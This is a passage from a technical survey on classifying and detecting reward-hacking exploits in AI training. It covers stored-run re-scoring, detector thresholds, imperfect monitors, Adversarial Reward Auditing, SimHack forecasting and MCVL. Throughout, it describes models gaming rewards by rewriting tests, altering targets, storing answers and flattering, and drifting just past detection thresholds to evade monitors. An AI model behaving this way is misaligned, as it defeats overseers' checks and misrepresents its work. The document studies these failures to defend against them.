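A team that has stored its agents' runs can sometimes apply the no-separate-fix rule without running the agents again. For each repair on the list, the team recalculates the reward of every stored run. The loss of run τ under repair r is

L(τ, r) = (R(τ) − Rᵣ(τ)) / R(τ),

where R is the original reward and Rᵣ is the repaired one. If the loss exceeds a chosen threshold, the repair counts as blocking the run. Runs that the same repairs block then form a class.

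The counterfactual test for causal routes re-scored the boats with each target giving reward only once. The table adds two more repairs, scored the same way.

| Run | Recorded score | Each target pays once | Finish line pays once | No lagoon targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 60 | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| B2 | 45 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| B3 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| B4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B5 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

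With a threshold of 90 percent, the first two repairs in the table give the groups {B1, B2, B3} and {B5}, and neither affects B4. Removing the lagoon targets separates B3 from B1 and B2, but also takes away three of the honest boat's four points. With a threshold of 50 percent, this repair would count as blocking B4 too. The team would then have to decide whether an honest boat that finishes the race with a lower score has "passed".

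Zhong and colleagues compared different stages of the KernelBench verifier by collecting the attacks once and re-scoring the same programs with each version. They explain that this was valid because the attacking model had no access to the verifier and got no feedback on whether an attack had passed. Changing the verifier could not have changed what the model submitted, so running the model again would only have added random variation.

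The method is less reliable when a repair changes what the agent can see or do. If the test file is read-only, the agent in C4 gets an error when it tries to edit the file. It might then give up, solve the task or look for another exploit. The team can restore the original test file and run the saved program against it to show that this program would have failed, but they still won't know what the agent would have submitted in the repaired environment. Likewise, a boat that sees no targets in the lagoon might never go there, so re-scoring its old route tests only that route.

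Further training creates a similar gap. An agent trained on the repaired reward may stop circling the lagoon and start shuttling across the finish line. The old runs would still be sorted correctly, but the repair would not have stopped the agent from exploiting its reward.

Zeng and colleagues describe such a sequence in a KernelBench task. The hacker's program returned correct results when the verifier checked them and worthless ones when it measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check the timed results as well. The hacker then calculated one correct result and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then changed the input for each run. Checking the timed results blocks the first exploit but not the second, so they are different exploits under the no-separate-fix rule.

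Finding these later exploits required attacking each repaired verifier again. On Terminal Bench, attackers that could read the verifier had a 63 percent success rate after repeated rounds of attack and repair. Their success rate was 83 percent when the fixer instead made one validated repair based on up to 15 attacks on the original isolated environment. A collection of stored runs can therefore omit many exploits that appear only after a repair.

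### Repairs to a learned reward model

Re-scoring works best when a repair changes only one part of the reward. Retraining a reward model can change the score of every answer, including honest ones. Suppose retraining on examples of flattery lowers the scores of flattering answers by 0.8 points on average and those of honest answers by 0.5, so the loss due to flattery is about 0.3 points. If the changes for individual answers typically vary by 0.6 points, the team can measure the average effect with enough answers, but it cannot reliably tell which answers had gained reward through flattery.

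The result may also depend on the training run. Two reward models trained on the same examples from different random starting points can score the same answer differently, so an answer might lose most of its gain under one model and keep it under the other. The classes could then change even though the team made the same repair.

A designer could avoid this by leaving the reward model unchanged and subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a classifier detects flattery. The designer would then know exactly how much reward each answer loses. But the repair would block whatever the classifier labels as flattery, so the resulting class of exploits would be no more reliable than the classifier's category.

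## Using a sameness rule in a detector

How finely a detector should divide exploits into classes depends on its purpose. One team may want to count the flaws in an environment so that it can fix them. Another may want to reduce the reward whenever an agent repeats an exploit in training, or to alert a person to an exploit nobody has seen before. False merges and false splits do different amounts of harm in each case.

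### What each error costs

Counting matters most to teams that repair environments. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. If a detector puts C4 in the same class as C1, engineers may add new test inputs, consider the problem solved and leave the test file open to editing. If it separates C1 from C2, an engineer loses perhaps an hour finding out that one repair covers both. Wrongly merging two exploits is therefore usually worse here than wrongly separating them, unless the flaw hidden by the merge is likely to turn up again soon, as Herter and colleagues assumed for program crashes.

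The effects of a false merge or split change if the detector lowers the reward each time an agent repeats an exploit. Merging C1 with C4 then does little harm, since both deserve a penalty, but merging C3 with C5 penalises honest work. A false split restarts the count whenever the agent changes its style, so the agent keeps gaining reward from the exploit.

For alerts, a false merge can leave a new exploit unreported. One duplicate alert takes little time to read, but a reviewer who gets 99 alerts about a single flaw may stop reading them carefully.

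### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that two exploits use the same flaw, M the cost of a false merge and S the cost of a false split. Grouping the two costs (1 − p)M on average, and separating them costs pS. Grouping is therefore cheaper when

p > M / (M + S).

If overlooking a flaw leads to 19 hours of extra work and checking a duplicate takes one hour, a team should group two exploits only if the probability that they are the same is above 95 percent. If wrongly separating two exploits instead leads to three times as much work as wrongly grouping them, the threshold is 25 percent.

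To turn this into a distance, the team can label a sample of pairs and record how often pairs at each distance share a flaw. The figures below are invented.

| Distance between two exploits | Share of pairs with the same flaw |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 85% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% |

The team that counts flaws should set its threshold at 0.1. For a pair at 0.15, the team would lose an average of 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 hours by grouping and only 0.85 hours by separating. The team with the 25 percent cutoff should set its threshold at 0.3, using the same embedding and labels.

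These percentages depend on the sample. If the agent starts finding many new flaws, fewer pairs at each distance will share a flaw, and the old threshold will merge too many runs. The total harm from wrong links also isn't the sum of the harm from each pair, because one wrong link can join two large clusters. The team should therefore check the finished clusters too, for example with purity and inverse purity. The calculation also assumes that both runs are exploits, so someone still has to establish that a run is an exploit before penalising it.

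### A staged detector

Embeddings identify flaws less well than judging the route to the reward or re-scoring runs under a repair, but they take less work per comparison. A detector could use embeddings to find candidate matches and the slower methods to decide which are the same exploit. The design below combines the rules already explained, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

Suppose a team has 1,000 flagged runs and a library of 50 known exploits, each of a different flaw.

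1. *Retrieval:* the detector embeds a summary of each run, with task-specific details removed as in Hodoscope, and finds the three nearest exploits in the library. This takes 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 distance calculations, which is very little work for a computer.
2. *Judgement:* a language model reads the run, its task and each of the three candidates, and decides whether the reward came by the same route. This takes 3,000 judgements instead of 50,000.
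3. *Re-scoring:* for each match that the judge accepts, the team re-scores the run under the repair that blocks the known exploit. If the run keeps its reward, the team rejects the match.

Judgement and re-scoring can correct false merges. For example, retrieval may place the honest program C5 next to C3, but a judge who knows the task can reject the match, and C5 will keep its reward when re-scored on fresh inputs.

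The judge and re-scoring can't correct a match that retrieval missed. Suppose 800 of the runs use known exploits and retrieval includes the right one among the three candidates 90 percent of the time. The detector can then identify at most 720 of those runs, even with a perfect judge and perfect re-scoring. If the judge accepts 95 percent of the 720 correct matches, 684 are left, and if re-scoring confirms 98 percent of those, the detector identifies about 670.

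The missed pairs are likely to be the difficult ones. A search using an embedding of raw code might never return C3 as a candidate for C1, and an embedding of positions would have the same problem with B3 and B1. Retrieval should therefore return more candidates. Keeping ten neighbours raises the number of judgements to 10,000, and keeping three from each of two different embeddings raises it to at most 6,000. The library also has to be kept free of near-copies, since near-copies of one exploit could fill all three places.

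A team can estimate how many matches it is missing by sampling 100 unmatched runs at random and having the judge compare each with the whole library, which takes 5,000 judgements. This will not reveal exploits in runs that nobody flagged.

Some teams could skip retrieval and test every run under every repair. If all the tasks share one verifier and re-scoring takes a fraction of a second, this may take less compute than 3,000 readings by a language model. It isn't possible when each task has its own verifier, or when a known exploit has no repair yet.

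### When the agent learns from the penalties

A detector that only reads stored runs has no effect on the agent. If a detector's output changes the reward, training will favour whatever behaviour still gets high reward, which may be the same exploit in a form that the detector does not match.

Suppose a detector removes all reward from any run within an occupancy distance of 0.2 of B1. B1 spends all 200 steps in the lagoon and scores 60, or 0.3 points per step. A boat that spends 150 steps there and drifts elsewhere for the other 50 is at a distance of 0.25, so it avoids the penalty. It still scores about 45 by exploiting the same flaw, compared with 4 for the honest run B4.

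Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. For the lagoon to yield no more points than an honest race, the boat could spend at most 13 steps there, which would require a threshold of about 0.93. But B4 is at a distance of 0.9, so the detector would then penalise the honest run too. If each target gives points only once, the lagoon is worth three points however the boat divides its time.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports similar drift in language models. The experiment patches loopholes as a model exploits them, imitating how societies amend their rules. Over 100 rounds in five environments, most of the top scores came early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing. Many patches addressed the visible wording of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in a subtler form. Some of the loopholes counted as new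 may therefore be old exploits in a different form.

A decline in an exploit doesn't show that the agent has lost it either. In their experiment with three flaws in test software, Beigi and colleagues switched a model to an honest reward for 80 steps, after which it exploited the tests in 3 percent of its outputs. When the flawed reward returned, the rate reached 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model.

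### Flat penalties in Countdown-Code

Penalties can still work well if the detector covers every way of using the flaw. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One holds a target and the numbers the model has to combine to reach it, and the other holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

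Two of the models cheated in different ways. A 7-billion-parameter model, first trained on examples that included about 1.2 percent cheating, almost always rewrote the test. A smaller model, trained only with reinforcement learning, changed the target instead. Under the no-separate-fix rule, these are two exploits, because making the test file read-only would block only the first model. But both require an edit that no honest solution needs, so a program that compares the files before and after can catch either one without measuring similarity.

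Khalifa and colleagues gave 1 point for an honest solution, 1 − p for a detected exploit and 0 for a failure, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If a model has probability q of solving a puzzle honestly, a detected exploit scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever q is below 1 − p. This threshold is 75 percent at p = 0.25 and 25 percent at p = 0.75.

All three penalties brought the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating below 20 percent, from more than 90 percent without them, and larger penalties worked better. Honest performance recovered and continued to improve. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but honest performance fell to zero with the stricter wording and levelled off near 40 percent with the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best. The model then almost never cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

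The penalties also reduced a different exploit. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in the reinforcement learning, the share of passing solutions that stored test answers or used similar tricks fell from 38 to 15 percent. On a harder set it fell from 14 to 3 percent. A penalty for one exploit can weaken a broader tendency to cheat. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained switched to another exploit instead, but that exploit still earned reward.

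Comparing files would not have caught the stored answers on HumanEval, so Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to label them. Comparing files also depends on working tests. With the faulty checkers in Gomez's experiment, this method would have flagged many runs that contained correct solutions.

### Monitors that make mistakes

Most environments have no such exact detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied imperfect detectors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments. It could overwrite tests in the first, agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis in the second, and pad biographies with false facts in the third. The detector was either a probe on the model's activations or a larger language model acting as a judge. They ran every experiment ten times.

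In the coding environment, most runs still ended in reward hacking when either monitor was used to apply a simple penalty. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did as well as the real ones or better, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so training can move the model towards them, whereas random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

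A monitor with 90 percent accuracy can be enough to make exploits earn less than honest attempts, depending on the size of the rewards. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it as an exploit. At 90 percent accuracy, an exploit therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. At 70 percent accuracy, an exploit would earn 1.4 points on average, and honest attempts would earn less than before because the monitor would wrongly penalise more of them.

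Accuracy before training did not predict which judge would work best. Four judges scored about the same on stored examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. In three runs where one judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 percent on the same outputs. Because the judges share some weaknesses, adding a second one to the staged detector would help less than if their mistakes were independent. Re-scoring is a better safeguard because it depends on what the program does, not on how a judge reads it.

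A stronger penalty suppressed hacking more, but it also put more pressure on the model to satisfy the monitor instead of solving the task. With the strongest graded penalty, 40 percent of runs degenerated into wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from shifting its internal representations away from the probe, although the model could still exploit the probe's existing errors. Dropping flagged outputs brought no benefit with judges.

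Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold that catches most exploits but raises more false alarms. Missing an exploit did more harm than penalising an honest run. With a lower threshold, a better judge and easier problems, hacking fell by 23 percentage points in the medical environment and by 86 in the biographies. A probe with similar improvements reduced hacking by only 9 points in the biographies. It had caught 68 percent of exploits in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged later.

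Each environment had only one main loophole, so the experiments show how errors affect a penalty but can't show whether separate classes would have worked better than a single class.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues built a detector on a reward model's activations that offers some evidence on this. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, first trains two networks against each other: a "Hacker" that searches for answers the reward model overrates, and an "Auditor" that estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for a high A, so the Auditor faces attempts to evade it before anyone uses it in ordinary training. A store of earlier exploits that the Auditor still misses helps keep it from forgetting them.

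The Auditor is then frozen, and the training reward R becomes

R · A^γ,

where γ sets the severity. Exploits with high rewards had an average A of 0.21, compared with 0.89 for genuine answers that the reward model scored about as highly. With γ = 2, an answer with the average A keeps 0.21², or 4 percent, of its reward if it is an exploit and 0.89², or 79 percent, if it is genuine. The measured averages were close to this, at 5 to 7 percent and 79 to 82 percent. Because the reduction is gradual, no sharp boundary separates answers that keep their full reward from answers that lose it.

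The table gives the results for the model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Problem | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The share of programming problems solved also rose, from 37.1 to 38.4 percent. But cheating on code was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning, and a higher γ would have suppressed more genuine answers.

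A single coarse class worked almost as well as three narrow ones. An Auditor trained on code, flattery and length together left cheating on code at 21.4 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for one trained on code alone, and the results for flattery and length were also close. Including every exploit in the training examples mattered much more, since an Auditor trained only on flattery left cheating on code at 48.2 percent. It therefore seems safe to penalize different exploits as one class if the training examples include all of them.

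Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which reduced cheating on code only to 32.3 percent. They explain that retraining is a one-time fix that an agent can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every answer. But the Auditor doesn't change during this training either, so the explanation is incomplete. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and it may miss failures caused by mistakes in the human preferences.

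### Forecasts based on categories

The choice of classes also affects attempts to predict reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts, before a training run starts, when exploits will take over. Its simulator gives every programming problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated answers and uses them to update the probabilities on all the problems. It uses a few real training runs to learn how strongly answers to one problem affect the probabilities on the others.

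The simulation reproduces some effects that are easy to calculate. If an exploit has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each answer, at least one of 16 attempts at a problem will contain it 15 percent of the time, and at least one of 64 attempts will contain it 47 percent of the time. With more attempts per problem, the exploit is more likely to appear and be reinforced, and hacking took over sooner in real runs with more attempts.

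Deng and colleagues define the *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the answers are exploits. After learning from ten runs of a small model, SimHack predicted the median onset for a larger model under eight training plans with an average error of 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent. They also used SimHack to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

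The onset depends on the categories. If 30 percent of answers use one exploit and another 30 percent use a different one, a single category for exploits has passed the halfway mark, but neither exploit has done so alone. Splitting a category can delay the onset or prevent it, but can never make it earlier. A forecast with one category can't predict which exploit will take over, or whether the agent will switch to another after a repair.

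The rules for assigning categories also matter. When a flaw lets the model supply its own tests, Deng and colleagues use an act-based definition that counts even a correct program as an exploit if its tests are too weak. Excluding those programs could only delay the onset. When a flaw rewards programs for passing the visible examples, they use a stricter rule and count a program as an exploit only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test. A program like C1 that returns 0 for unknown inputs could pass one hidden test by luck and so be classed as "other".

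SimHack can handle more categories, but the experiments used only these three. Dividing exploits into more categories would leave fewer examples in each, so the forecasts could become less accurate even if the categories matched the flaws better.

### Doing without a sameness rule

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a way to block exploits without deciding which of them are the same. The method, MCVL, works with agents that store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. Before storing a new transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state), it tests what learning from that transition would do:

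1. It predicts the reward with a model trained on earlier experience. If the prediction is close to the actual reward, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores their behaviour with the agent's current estimates of reward and future value.
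4. If the copy that learned from the transition scores lower, the method discards the transition and restarts the episode.

If the scores are never more than ε from the true return, the difference between two scores is wrong by at most 2ε. The method therefore always rejects a transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

In four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned the planted exploits. Discarding a transition worked better than storing it with a large negative reward. Once the agent has stored transitions with this penalty, its copies no longer learn the exploit during the test, so comparing them no longer shows the harm.

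Much of this success may come from the starting data, which has to be free of exploits. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions without the flaw, and for the robots they used random movements, which rarely triggered the flaw. An agent that kept using the reward model learned from this data, without testing any transitions, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one task where the reward model was wrong, this agent failed badly while MCVL did not.

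MCVL also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Nearly all the tests used the real environment to simulate the two copies. In one grid world, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only with a simulation that tracked the tomatoes' true condition.

The method would probably not stop the boat in CoastRunners, as the paper acknowledges. An agent that races as intended also earns points for hitting targets, so the reward model can learn to predict reward for those hits. The hits in the lagoon then earn the predicted reward, and the method stores them without a test. The method can catch a reward that conflicts with what the agent has already learned, but not a flaw that is part of the ordinary reward from the start.

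MCVL does not produce a list of flaws either. To repair the environment, a team would still have to sort the rejected transitions by cause, which requires a sameness rule.
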